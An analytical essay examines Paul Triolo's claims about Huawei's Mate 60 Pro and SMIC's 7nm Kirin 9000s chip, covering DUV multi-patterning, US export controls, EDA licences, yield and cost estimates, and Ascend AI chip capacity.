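# Paul Triolo on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7nm chip

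## The phone, the chip and the US controls

The Mate 60 Pro is a smartphone that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, put on sale in China on 29 August 2023. Its main processor, the Kirin 9000s, drew more attention than the phone itself. Huawei's design unit, HiSilicon, designed the chip, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China, made it on what the industry calls a 7nm-class process. Since 2019 the US government had been building up export controls meant to deny both companies access to chipmaking at that level. Within days, people disagreed about whether the chip showed that those controls had failed or only how much it cost to get around them.

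Paul Triolo was one of the analysts reporters consulted. He leads technology policy work at Albright Stonebridge Group, a Washington consultancy. He was previously an engineer at a semiconductor testing firm and spent more than 25 years in the US government, according to his firm's biography, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. He is also a former non-resident senior associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank (CSIS, *Paul Triolo*). His firm advises semiconductor companies, consumer electronics companies and others in the AI supply chain, according to the author note in The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, so the rules he comments on directly affect its clients' industries.

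### How a foundry makes a 7nm chip

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. SMIC is one, and TSMC in Taiwan is the largest. Foundries build transistors and wiring in layers on wafers, which are silicon discs that measure 300 mm across for advanced chips. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes how a lithography machine prints each layer. The machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, then shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. It then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Other machines etch the printed pattern into the material underneath or deposit new material on top. When all the layers are done, the foundry cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip.

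The yield is the share of those dies that work. It largely determines what a chip costs, because a foundry spends about the same on a wafer however many of its dies work. By simple geometry, roughly 600 dies the size of the Kirin 9000s (107 mm²) fit on a wafer. An 80% yield would give 480 working processors, while a 20% yield would give 120, at four times the wafer cost per processor.

The "7nm" is the name of a process node, a generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, but nothing on a 7nm chip has to measure 7 nanometres. In a typical process of this class the finest wires run about 40nm apart, centre to centre. The fins, upright ridges of silicon that form the body of each transistor, stand about 30nm apart. Those are the distances a lithography machine has to reach, and the smallest feature that it can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh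 criterion, which ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for these machines, gives as:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their minimum CD is about 36nm. In practice they reach 38nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. A 38nm line needs a gap of about the same width beside it, so the centres of lines made in one DUV exposure can be no closer than about 76nm. A 7nm-class chip needs them 40nm apart or less. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5nm. ASML's most advanced EUV machines have a lower NA of 0.55, according to its *Lenses and mirrors*, but the formula still gives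 them a minimum CD of about 6nm.

SMIC has DUV machines but no EUV machines, so to get from 76nm to 40nm it has to use multi-patterning, which means building one fine layer out of several coarser steps. In one common version, the foundry prints lines 80nm apart, which DUV can manage, and deposits a thin film over everything, including the sides of the lines. It then etches straight down, which strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides. When the foundry removes the original lines, two thin walls of film remain in place of each one, spaced 40nm apart, and it uses these walls as a stencil to etch the layer below. The fins need a second round of this process. Because the method produces only long unbroken lines, the foundry also needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit needs a gap.

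For less regular patterns, the foundry splits the design across two or more masks. It prints and etches the first set of shapes, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the spaces between. The second set has to land within a few nanometres of its proper place. If it doesn't, wires touch where they shouldn't or fail to connect.

CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* puts the number of DUV uses for SMIC's 7nm chip at three to four. Each pass takes up machine time that could have gone to another wafer, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners makes fewer wafers a month. Each pass also adds a chance that a misalignment or stray particle will ruin a die, and these losses compound. If, for illustration, a die had a 99% chance of surviving each patterning step, 74% of dies would still work after 30 steps and only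 55% after 60. Outside estimates of SMIC's actual yield differ widely.

The extra steps in multi-patterning also require advanced deposition and etching tools that work closely with the lithography scanner. Triolo stressed this in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, an early 2024 essay in *American Affairs*, and noted that public commentary tends to discuss only lithography. This matters for the controls because some of the leading makers of chipmaking tools are American.

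Making 7nm chips without EUV was not new in 2023. TSMC began volume production of its first 7nm process in the second quarter of 2018, using DUV. A year later it added a version that used EUV, and TSMC (2019) reported that this version matched the original's yields while fitting 15% to 20% more circuitry into the same area. Intel has also made 7nm products without EUV. In *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, Dick James of the Canadian research firm TechInsights blamed the ban on selling EUV machines to China for a mistaken belief among journalists and politicians that 7nm chips require them. He considers DUV perfectly capable of making these chips, though production takes longer and yields are probably lower. Unlike TSMC, SMIC could not move on from multi-patterning to EUV.

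### The restrictions, 2019 to 2022

The US government first restricted sales to Huawei. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List. Exports to organisations on the list need a licence. The rule took effect on 16 May 2019 and set a presumption that the bureau would refuse any licence application. The bureau based the listing on a US indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran.

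That still left Huawei free to have its processors made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the bureau targeted this route by amending the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over foreign-made goods that are the product of certain US technology or software. In August the Commerce Department (2020) extended the restriction to any transaction in such goods where a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. TSMC stopped making Huawei's 5G chips that September, according to CSIS, and by the third quarter of 2022 Huawei had reportedly used up its stockpile. The China Project's *Huawei’s made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* reports that Huawei's Mate 50 phone ran on a 4G chip sold by the American firm Qualcomm under a US licence. Huawei's share of the world handset market fell from nearly 20% in 2020 to 4% in 2022.

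SMIC was the obvious replacement for TSMC, and Washington had already been trying to hold it back. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer that several news organisations identified as SMIC. US officials tried to find a way to block the sale. Their rules would have applied if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but an audit found that they did not, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch, and gave the prime minister an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it.

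SMIC went on the Entity List in December 2020, on softer terms than Huawei. Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China* explains that the presumption of refusal covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and that the bureau would judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" limited the rule's reach, because a DUV scanner that prints 7nm chips can also print 28nm ones and so is hard to call uniquely required for the smaller size. A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC was mostly making older kinds of chip and that to reach 10nm "they certainly would need a U.S. tool", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China’s SMIC* (2020). That may well have been right, but it did not mean that SMIC lacked the tools or could not buy them.

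The broadest measures came on 7 October 2022. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the US would seek as large a lead over China in chips as possible, rather than a fixed one. The bureau summarised the new rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of the equipment to make advanced chips. Suppliers needed a licence to ship items to any plant in China that made logic chips, the kind that process data, at 16nm or 14nm and below with non-planar transistors, such as those with fins. If the plant was Chinese-owned, the bureau would presume refusal. Americans also needed a licence to support production at such plants, and the US toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled their American staff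 out of Chinese facilities.

By Triolo's account in American Affairs, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the other equipment, had wanted controls to start at 10nm or below. But over the summer of 2022, the US Department of Defense had grown concerned at reports that SMIC was already making chips with some layers at 7nm, so US officials set the threshold at 16/14nm. The three-way talks then broke down, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar but not identical controls early in 2023. If Triolo is right, US officials knew when they wrote the October 2022 rules that SMIC could make something close to a 7nm chip, and the Mate 60 Pro should have surprised them less than it seemed to.

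### The mining chip and the phone

The reports concerned a processor for mining bitcoin. In July 2022 TechInsights, which takes chips apart and measures them, announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made the chip on a 7nm process. This process was N+1, SMIC's first in the 7nm class. The last SMIC node TechInsights had examined was 14nm.

Some specialists doubted the 7nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the fins were spaced more widely than in TSMC's 10nm process, and that two other key spacings were the same as in that process. A follow-up comparison by TechInsights, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, upheld the label and found similarities with TSMC's 7nm process, but it could not support the title's claim about equipment. Jason Abt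 of TechInsights had explained in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* that such an analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but not which tools a foundry used. He expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited.

The N+1 mining chip was also easier to make than the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. It was made in small quantities, which according to TechInsights left it less sensitive to variation in the process, and it did not show that SMIC could build the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs.

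Huawei launched the phone without notice and gave no details of the processor on its website, according to TechNode's *Huawei confirms Mate 60 Pro exclusively for China, no overseas launch* (2023). Buyers who ran speed tests found it was as fast as 5G phones. The 512-gigabyte version cost 6,999 yuan (about $960), and Chinese media put sales at 800,000 by 1 September, according to The China Project's *Huawei’s latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* (2023). The launch came while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary responsible for the controls, was visiting China, and observers disagreed over whether the timing was deliberate.

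TechInsights obtained a phone and published its first findings within days. Marks on the die pointed to SMIC. To establish the node, TechInsights measured the spacing of the gates, the fins and the lowest layers of wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than those of 5nm processes, so the firm concluded that the chip was 7nm-class and made with N+2, SMIC's second-generation process. The die measured 107 mm², 2% larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9000. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on a 5nm process, so Huawei had gone back a generation in manufacturing to get a processor made in China. TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, said that SMIC had made the chip without EUV tools. Abt's explanation suggests that nobody can tell this directly from the die. The claim rests on the fact that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, never shipped one to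 China, which is good evidence. ASML's 2018 Dutch licence expired unused, and the company had not received another by the time the phone appeared.

The Mate 60 Pro used Chinese suppliers for several radio components that had come from American ones in earlier Huawei models, but it relied on foreign memory. TechInsights reported in *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) that both kinds of memory chip in the phone came from SK Hynix of South Korea. SK Hynix replied that it had stopped doing business with Huawei when the US restrictions came in, and opened an investigation. The China Project later reported that Huawei had stockpiled the memory before the 2020 sanctions, but TechInsights traced the first appearance of the working-memory chip to a 2021 Lenovo phone, which casts doubt on that explanation.

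## What Triolo said the chip showed

The Washington Post quoted Triolo on the Mate 60 Pro on 2 September 2023, four days after the phone went on sale. According to Asia Business Daily's *US 'Shocked' by Huawei's New Product... Were Sanctions Ineffective?*, which describes the Post's story, he said that Chinese firms could evidently design and make capable products without US technology, though not quite at the level of the best Western models. He thought the geopolitical consequences were significant.

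A few days later he was more guarded. He told The China Project that the processor was an important leap in defiance of US efforts, but behind what TSMC made for companies like Apple. He said Huawei and SMIC would find it difficult "to keep replicating this success" as the leading edge kept moving. He thought they probably saw their process as a "stopgap" until Chinese industry had something resembling EUV lithography, which was "still some years off".

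On 1 October he published his own article, *What Huawei’s New Mate 60 Means for China* (2023), in The Wire China. It opens with the recovery of Huawei, which had appeared to be fading after it lost access to the latest chips and Google's software. The subheading calls for "a nuanced debate" about how effective US trade policy had been.

His fullest statement came early in 2024, in the American Affairs essay and a short commentary on it, CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*. By then he was calling the phone an "unsurprising result" of how Chinese chip companies had adjusted to the controls. He also argued more generally that an applied science like chipmaking offers many routes to the same performance, so controls cannot block it, and that they give Chinese firms a reason to design out American technology. Much of this depends on how he thinks SMIC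 and Huawei made the chip.

### How SMIC and Huawei did it

Triolo wrote in American Affairs that SMIC "already had access to all of the tools" it needed for the Kirin 9000s, and that the techniques were well known in the industry. His footnote to that passage cites the Wire China article, so he seems to have held this view within about a month of the launch.

Triolo says the work took place at Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation (SMSC), a joint venture between SMIC and two state-backed investment funds. SMSC's plant in Shanghai specialises in chips at 14nm and below. Triolo's industry sources told him it had a well-developed 12nm process. It also runs the N+1 and N+2 processes and makes the Ascend AI processors. The US gave SMSC the customer it needed by cutting Huawei off from TSMC. One insider told Triolo that SMIC's work on transistors with fins probably "would have gone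 nowhere if Huawei had not lost access to TSMC".

SMIC used ASML's DUV machines for lithography. Triolo thinks SMIC almost certainly has many of them, including the advanced 2050i, and he reports that it asked ASML in mid-2023 to speed up deliveries of that model. TSMC used ASML's older 19XX series for some critical layers of its 7nm chips before it had EUV. SMIC did the same in 2022 and 2023 with the 19XX series and newer machines. The US did not restrict the 19XX series until 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone went on sale. Triolo writes that SMIC had a mixture of foreign and Chinese equipment for etching and deposition.

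HiSilicon also needed electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out a chip and check it before manufacture. Western suppliers, led by the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, dominate this market. According to Triolo, Huawei and HiSilicon bought many ten-year licences from the leading suppliers in 2019, probably just before they went on the Entity List. The software already supported 7nm then. Huawei later lost access to updates and support, but the licences would last until about 2029. Triolo concludes that HiSilicon probably used Western software to design the Kirin 9000s.

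Other analysts were less sure. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, quoted in Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House*, said that Huawei seemed to have EDA tools it was "not supposed to have". He did not know whether it had obtained them illicitly, but thought it more likely that the Chinese had developed their own. ChinaTalk's *Holes in the chip design software* assumes the software was American and considers whether Huawei hacked it or exploited loopholes in the rules.

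Triolo's account doesn't require theft or a Chinese breakthrough, and it fits better with what Huawei has said about its own software. In early 2023 a senior Huawei official said that the company and its partners had basically localised EDA tools for chips above 14nm, which excludes 7nm. The Chinese firm Empyrean claimed that year that its tools could fully support 7nm digital chips, but HiSilicon must have finished most of its design work by then. Triolo later revised one detail, writing in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that HiSilicon appears to get upgrades and support after all, through a secondary market.

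He also says that SMIC makes Huawei's advanced chips from designs "adapted" from ones that TSMC used to manufacture. For the Kirin 9000s, that adaptation involved a good deal of new work. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* notes that the chip has a different floorplan from the Kirin 9000, meaning that its circuit blocks sit in different places, and uses processor cores Huawei developed itself. Engineers also cannot use a layout drawn for TSMC's 5nm process unchanged on a 7nm line at SMIC. Still, HiSilicon had earlier work to build on. Eric Chen, an analyst quoted by DIGITIMES, thought HiSilicon could feasibly upgrade and adjust the old Kirin 9000 design because it had known how to design 7nm chips before the sanctions.

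Much of Triolo's account rests on unnamed sources. He wrote for CSIS that he had deliberately left out specifics about some of them because the subject had become so sensitive in both countries, and that he had written from the viewpoint of the global industry. This is a reason for some caution about details such as the 2019 licences, but separate reporting supports his account of the manufacturing equipment.

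### What "without US technology" can mean

A Bloomberg report from March 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024), named two of the foreign suppliers. Anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter said that SMIC had made Huawei's 7nm chip with machines from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, as well as from ASML. Some of them said that SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 ban. None of the companies confirmed the story, but it is easy to believe because both American firms had staff working in Chinese chip plants until that ban.

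Taken literally, Triolo's statement to the Post was wrong. SMIC made the processor on American machines, and by Triolo's own account, HiSilicon probably designed it with American software. The Commerce official who said in 2020 that SMIC would need a US tool to make a chip this advanced seems to have been right.

The claim is better supported if it is about the parts inside the phone. The Mate 60 Pro did not use a Qualcomm processor, as the Mate 50 had. Beijing OnMicro, a company backed by Huawei's investment arm, made the module that sends and receives radio signals. In an early estimate for The China Project, Hutcheson said the share of Chinese components, including the intellectual property on the chips, had risen by about 50% compared with earlier Huawei phones. The memory was still foreign, but it was Korean.

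It can also mean that Huawei and SMIC managed without further American help. SMIC was making these chips in 2023, after the US toolmakers had withdrawn their American staff and while Washington was blocking new sales to SMIC's advanced plants. This seems to me the most defensible reading of Triolo's remark. It is still a substantial claim, because SMIC's engineers had to keep a difficult process running on machines whose makers could no longer fully support them. But SMIC was using technology it had already bought, and Triolo expected trouble in keeping foreign equipment running without reliable access to spare parts and software upgrades. Koc and Hawkins also reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many of the machines in China, so SMIC was not entirely without foreign help.

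Buying the machines legally did not necessarily make it legal to use them for Huawei. The foreign direct product rule, as amended in 2020, may well cover a processor made for Huawei on American machines. The US government opened an investigation into the chip after the launch.

Triolo's wording in 2024 was more careful. He called the phone a "harbinger" of how Chinese companies would "engineer around" US restrictions, which they can do while using American machines. But in the same essay he also gave the Mate 60 as an example of a product with a largely domestic supply chain. That description is generous, because the phone has Korean memory and a processor made on Dutch and American equipment.

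### A stopgap, and no surprise

Triolo used "stopgap" to describe SMIC's process. SMIC could reach 7nm with multi-patterning but would need even more of it to make denser circuits, while TSMC had EUV. In the 2024 essay, Triolo conceded that Chinese firms might stretch DUV to 5nm, but he still thought it was not a long-term solution and that more advanced nodes would require EUV.

In the later essay, Triolo also wrote, more hopefully, that Western machines could serve as "a bridge to an all-domestic future". In September he had discussed whether Huawei and SMIC could keep pace with their competitors. The essay is more concerned with a lower bar, whether they could keep going until Chinese toolmakers were ready. Two years later, in early 2026, he described SMIC as still relying on ASML's DUV machines for 7nm production, and he found progress on Chinese EUV very hard to assess.

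Triolo called the result unsurprising in 2024, after the fact, when that is easier to say. In the American Affairs essay he also called the phone a "major breakthrough". The two descriptions are compatible if the surprise was the product. After TechInsights found the 7nm mining chip in July 2022, nobody following the industry should have been astonished that SMIC could make something at that level. It was harder to foresee that within about a year SMIC would be supplying a much more demanding processor for a flagship phone, in large enough quantities for Huawei to sell hundreds of thousands of phones in a few days.

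Triolo presented the phone as the result of adjustments that companies made after the October 2022 controls, but most of the developments he described came earlier. Huawei bought the software licences in 2019 and lost access to TSMC in 2020. SMIC had a 7nm-class process by mid-2022, and it reportedly had its American machines before the October rules. After those rules, SMIC mainly had to adjust to the loss of American staff and support. The phone is therefore better evidence of how Chinese firms responded to the earlier restrictions on Huawei than of their response to the October 2022 controls.

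### Many paths, and fewer American suppliers

Triolo's broadest claim is that the US approach "will founder on the rocks of reality". Washington assumes that withholding key technology will stop Chinese companies from doing certain things. He objects that an applied science has "no single path to achieving technological performance levels" but many difficult ones, and that Chinese firms will find some that work well enough.

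I think this is compatible with his view that China needs EUV to make more advanced chips, because "performance" can improve without smaller features. Engineers can also improve the design, or package several small dies together so that they work as one large chip, and Triolo expected much of the Chinese industry's progress to come from such methods. There may also be more than one way to develop EUV. He described a proposal from researchers at Tsinghua University for a particle accelerator that would supply light to several dozen lithography machines at once, in a system the size of a football field. He considered it far from commercial use.

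In May 2026 Huawei went further and set out plans for 1.4nm chips. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) noted that making them in large quantities would defy the industry consensus that mass production at 5nm and below requires EUV. If Huawei succeeds, Triolo's point about many paths will have proved more accurate than his point about a stopgap.

Triolo also argues that the October 2022 controls gave Chinese foundries a reason to use domestic chipmaking tools. A new tool has to be proven in high-volume production, and a foundry that tries one puts its own output at risk. While Chinese foundries could buy the best foreign machines, they had little reason to take that risk for a domestic supplier, so domestic suppliers got little practice. Triolo reports that equipment from the Chinese toolmaker Naura replaced many American machines at YMTC, a large memory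 manufacturer, and that Naura forecast revenue growth of 42% to 57% for 2023. He says SMIC had set up production lines that used no foreign technology apart from the lithography machines, starting with older chips at 40nm. He thought Western toolmakers might end up as the biggest victims, shut out of a market they had dominated.

Beijing already wanted domestic tools before the controls. It launched a programme to develop chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, in 2008, and its Made in China 2025 strategy dates from 2015. Triolo argues that chip companies largely ignored the production targets associated with that strategy, and that the lithography effort moved slowly until the controls spurred it on. The evidence from Naura supports him on what companies were willing to buy, but it does not show that the government would have given up without the controls.

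Progress has also been uneven. In December 2023 a state-owned backer of SMEE, China's main lithography company, announced that SMEE had developed a 28nm machine, then removed the post. According to Triolo's 2026 account, the first one reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, roughly three years behind schedule. Materials are also a weak point. Triolo cites a Chinese investment firm's 2022 estimate that domestic suppliers provided less than 2% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. None of this refutes the claim about many paths, but that claim would be hard to refute because it sets no date by which Chinese firms should succeed and no limit on what they might spend.

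### Why 29 August?

Triolo's sources told him that "pressure from the highest levels" made Huawei release the phone during Raimondo's visit, over the company's objections. In his commentary for CSIS, he called it a "not-so-subtle message". At the time, the China analyst Bill Bishop had called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed.

Analysts at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, described the launch as probably a marketing campaign aimed at Apple, to win customers before the iPhone 15 came out (Toh, 2023, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*). If that was the aim, it worked, as Huawei took second place in the Chinese smartphone market in the first week of September, before Apple's event.

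Huawei does seem to have brought the launch forward. Industry observers told China's state-run Global Times that the company had planned to present the phone in mid-to-late September, and they too mentioned competition with Apple (*Netizens excited over Huawei’s latest Mate60 series*, 2023). TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* gives the planned date as 12 September, the day of the iPhone launch. Huawei's own announcement instead tied the launch to the shipment of its 100 millionth Mate phone.

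Competition with Apple explains why Huawei would launch early, but it could have done so on any day in the preceding fortnight. Political pressure would explain why it launched on that particular day. It would also fit the oddly quiet launch, with no event and no details of the processor, since a company that feared new sanctions had good reason not to advertise the chip. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the claim that Huawei objected rests entirely on Triolo's unnamed sources. Both motives may have played a part. Triolo expected more such launches, with Chinese companies under pressure to show off finished products while hiding how they had made them. He warned that this would make their progress harder to measure.

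## Yields, cost and scale

Triolo doubted whether Huawei and SMIC could repeat the Mate 60 Pro, partly because of yield. He told The China Project in September 2023 that SMIC could make the Kirin 9000s for commercial use, but with lower yields than it got on less advanced chips. He gave no figure, and this was a fairly safe claim about a new process that relied so heavily on multi-patterning. Others estimated yields ranging from under 10% to the equivalent of about 86%. SMIC does not publish its yields, so they relied on leaks, photographs of the chip and assumptions.

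### The 2023 estimates

Douglas Fuller, a professor at Copenhagen Business School who studies China's chip industry, gave the lowest figure. He told The China Project that the yield was below 10%, according to industry rumours, and called this terrible. In his view the Chinese state was paying for the waste, which suited Huawei but was a poor way to improve Chinese manufacturing. He did not say where the rumours came from.

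Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called the 10% figure nonsense. They write for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and sources in China had told them that SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes. A common formula turns a defect count into a yield:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The Kirin 9000s covers 1.07 cm², so 0.14 defects per cm² would leave about 86% of the dies working. The yield would be 10% only if SMIC's wafers had more than two defects per cm², about fifteen times as many.

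Patel and his co-authors had two other reasons for optimism. In TechInsights' cross-sections of the chip, the fins and the lowest layers of wiring looked clean and uniform, while a process with problems would tend to produce wavy ones. Buyers' speed tests also showed little difference between phones. That matters because working chips still vary in speed and power use, and a company with too few good ones can lower its standard and sell the weaker ones too. When Qualcomm moved a phone chip to a new Samsung process that yielded badly, phones with the same chip differed by as much as 10%.

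Both observations are limited to chips that had already passed their tests, the one TechInsights cut up and those in the phones that buyers tested. Huawei could have got equally uniform phones from a poor process by throwing away most of the dies, provided that somebody paid for them, which is what Fuller alleged. Patel himself told Zhang and Schneider (2023), in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, that the leaked defect figure was hearsay and that all of his evidence was soft.

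Raimondo, the commerce secretary, avoided the question of yield. She told a House committee on 19 September that the US had no evidence that China could make 7nm chips "at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023). She was describing what her department knew, and she did not say how many chips would count as "at scale". Huawei's early sales could not show whether the yield was high either, because even at a 10% yield, the first 800,000 phones would have needed only about 13,400 wafers, which SMIC could have processed over several months before the launch.

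In February 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing three people close to Chinese chip companies, that SMIC was charging 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7nm and 5nm products. The article, which Today in the Markets reposted, also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. That would mean a yield below 30% if TSMC's was about 90%. Chip engineers cited by Asia Times thought SMIC might reach 50% at 7nm.

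The price and yield in the FT's report are hard to reconcile unless someone was absorbing a loss. Foundries usually sell whole wafers, so the customer pays for the dies that fail. On those terms, Huawei would have paid over four times as much per working chip as a TSMC customer. If SMIC instead charged only for working chips, a 50% premium would have fallen far short of making up for a yield a third as high as TSMC's.

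A later estimate falls between Fuller's and SemiAnalysis's. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, wrote in 2025 that SMIC's 7nm yield was under 40% when production for Huawei began in the second half of 2023. Sankar based the estimate, which LaPedus quotes in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, on checks with companies in the supply chain. Together with the FT's figure, it makes a launch yield of 20% to 40% more likely than either extreme. A yield in that range would still have been poor, but much better than Fuller had heard.

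### What yield does to cost and capacity

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of SMIC's real costs. It assumes a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 596 complete dies of 107 mm². It also assumes Huawei needs 16 million processors a year, because sources in the phone's supply chain told Chinese media in September 2023 that Huawei had raised its production plans to 15–17 million phones. The last column applies the yield formula to a much larger die, of the size common in AI processors, on the same wafers.

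| Yield of phone chip | Working dies per wafer | Cost per working die | Wafers a month for 16 million phones | Yield of a 600 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | $168 | 22,400 | almost none |
| 50% | 298 | $34 | 4,500 | 2% |
| 90% | 536 | $19 | 2,500 | 55% |

Huawei could have sold the phone even at Fuller's rumoured yield. A $168 processor is expensive, but the 512-gigabyte Mate 60 Pro sold for about $960. Each processor would have cost about $150 more than at a 90% yield, or $2.4 billion a year for 16 million phones. Huawei's revenue in 2023 was close to $100 billion, so Huawei and the state could have covered the extra cost together for some time if they thought it worthwhile.

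Wafer supply would have been a tighter limit than money. In his early 2024 essay for American Affairs, Triolo wrote that the ASML machines SMIC already had could let it add 7nm capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month. With that many wafers, SMIC could have made twice as many chips as the phone needed, even at a 10% yield. But the capacity figure is thinly sourced. Triolo's footnote leads to an April 2023 post on X by TP Huang, an industry observer whom he thanks for help with the essay. Huang wrote the post four months before the phone appeared.

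Patel and colleagues had also heard 50,000, rumoured for SMIC's first 7nm factory, and at first thought it was too high. They settled on 30,000, which can be reconstructed from a report they had heard that the factory would have 15 advanced DUV scanners by mid-2024. If each scanner exposes 165 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 60 exposures, the factory can finish about 30,000 wafers a month, but only if the scanners never stop. On the other hand, only about 40 of the 60 layers need the best machines.

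Both figures described what the machines might produce. By mid-2025 Sankar put SMIC's 7nm capacity at around 20,000 wafers a month, of which Huawei was buying about 15,000. That capacity was well below Triolo's figure, which he had called only a possibility. It was also far more than the phone alone required at the 60% to 70% yield that Sankar estimated SMIC had reached by then. He still expected SMIC's yields to limit Huawei's phone shipments that year. But if Huawei had used all 15,000 wafers a month for phones, it would have had more than 50 million processors a year, even at the larger die size of its newer chips. Any shortage of phones therefore probably had as much to do with the other chips Huawei was making on the same process as with yields.

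### Why AI chips are harder

The most important of those other chips are the Ascend AI processors. A 600 mm² die has 5.6 times the area of the Kirin 9000s, so it has 5.6 times as many defects on average. Under the formula, its yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the power of 5.6. A 90% yield for the phone chip therefore implies about 55% for the AI chip, and a 50% yield implies about 2%. Large dies also use the wafer's area less efficiently. Only about 90 fit on a wafer, so a 55% yield gives about 50 working AI chips, compared with 536 working phone chips at a 90% yield.

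Real losses are usually smaller than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves other parts of the wafer clean, and designers can switch off a faulty core on a large chip and sell the rest. Sam Wang, a consultant quoted by LaPedus, estimated that yields for three Huawei designs on SMIC's 7nm-class process ranged from 46% for a phone processor to 25% for a large AI chip. For a 5nm-class process, he estimated 36% to 15%. He said only that these figures rested on "certain assumptions", and the drop is too small to have come from the simple formula.

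SemiAnalysis was too optimistic about yields. Patel and his co-authors calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could produce over 10 million dies a year the size of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, "even with 50% yields". But for the H100's 814 mm² die, their own figure of 0.14 defects per cm² implies a yield of about 32%. SMIC could still make millions of these dies a year, but only if it used those wafers for nothing else.

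Triolo's numbers are smaller. In *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs in November 2024, he noted reports that the Ascend 910B's yield had been only 20% that summer, when trouble with SMIC's foreign equipment probably slowed production. He thought the yield had probably reached about 40% by October, which would double capacity to roughly a million Ascend chips a year. A 40% yield on a 600 mm² die implies that about 85% of chips the size of the Kirin 9000s would work. That is better than Sankar's estimate for the following year, so either Huawei was salvaging many partly faulty AI chips or one of the two estimates is wrong.

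SMIC did not make all of the Ascend chips, so counting finished chips would not show how many it produced. Triolo's early 2024 essay credited SMIC with the whole series, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a system containing 910B chips and concluded that TSMC had manufactured them, possibly for an intermediary called Sophgo. The companies involved denied it. Triolo reported the finding in his November article. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says that no outsider knows how many 910Bs SMIC made.

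AI chips were still in short supply in 2026. In AI Proem's interview *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, recorded around June or July that year, Triolo expected SMIC to add a good deal of advanced capacity over the following six months, perhaps doubling it. He said Huawei used to get most of SMIC's advanced wafers but now competes for them with start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads and with internet companies that design their own chips. He had heard in China that SMIC cut one start-up's promised allocation after a large cloud company offered more money.

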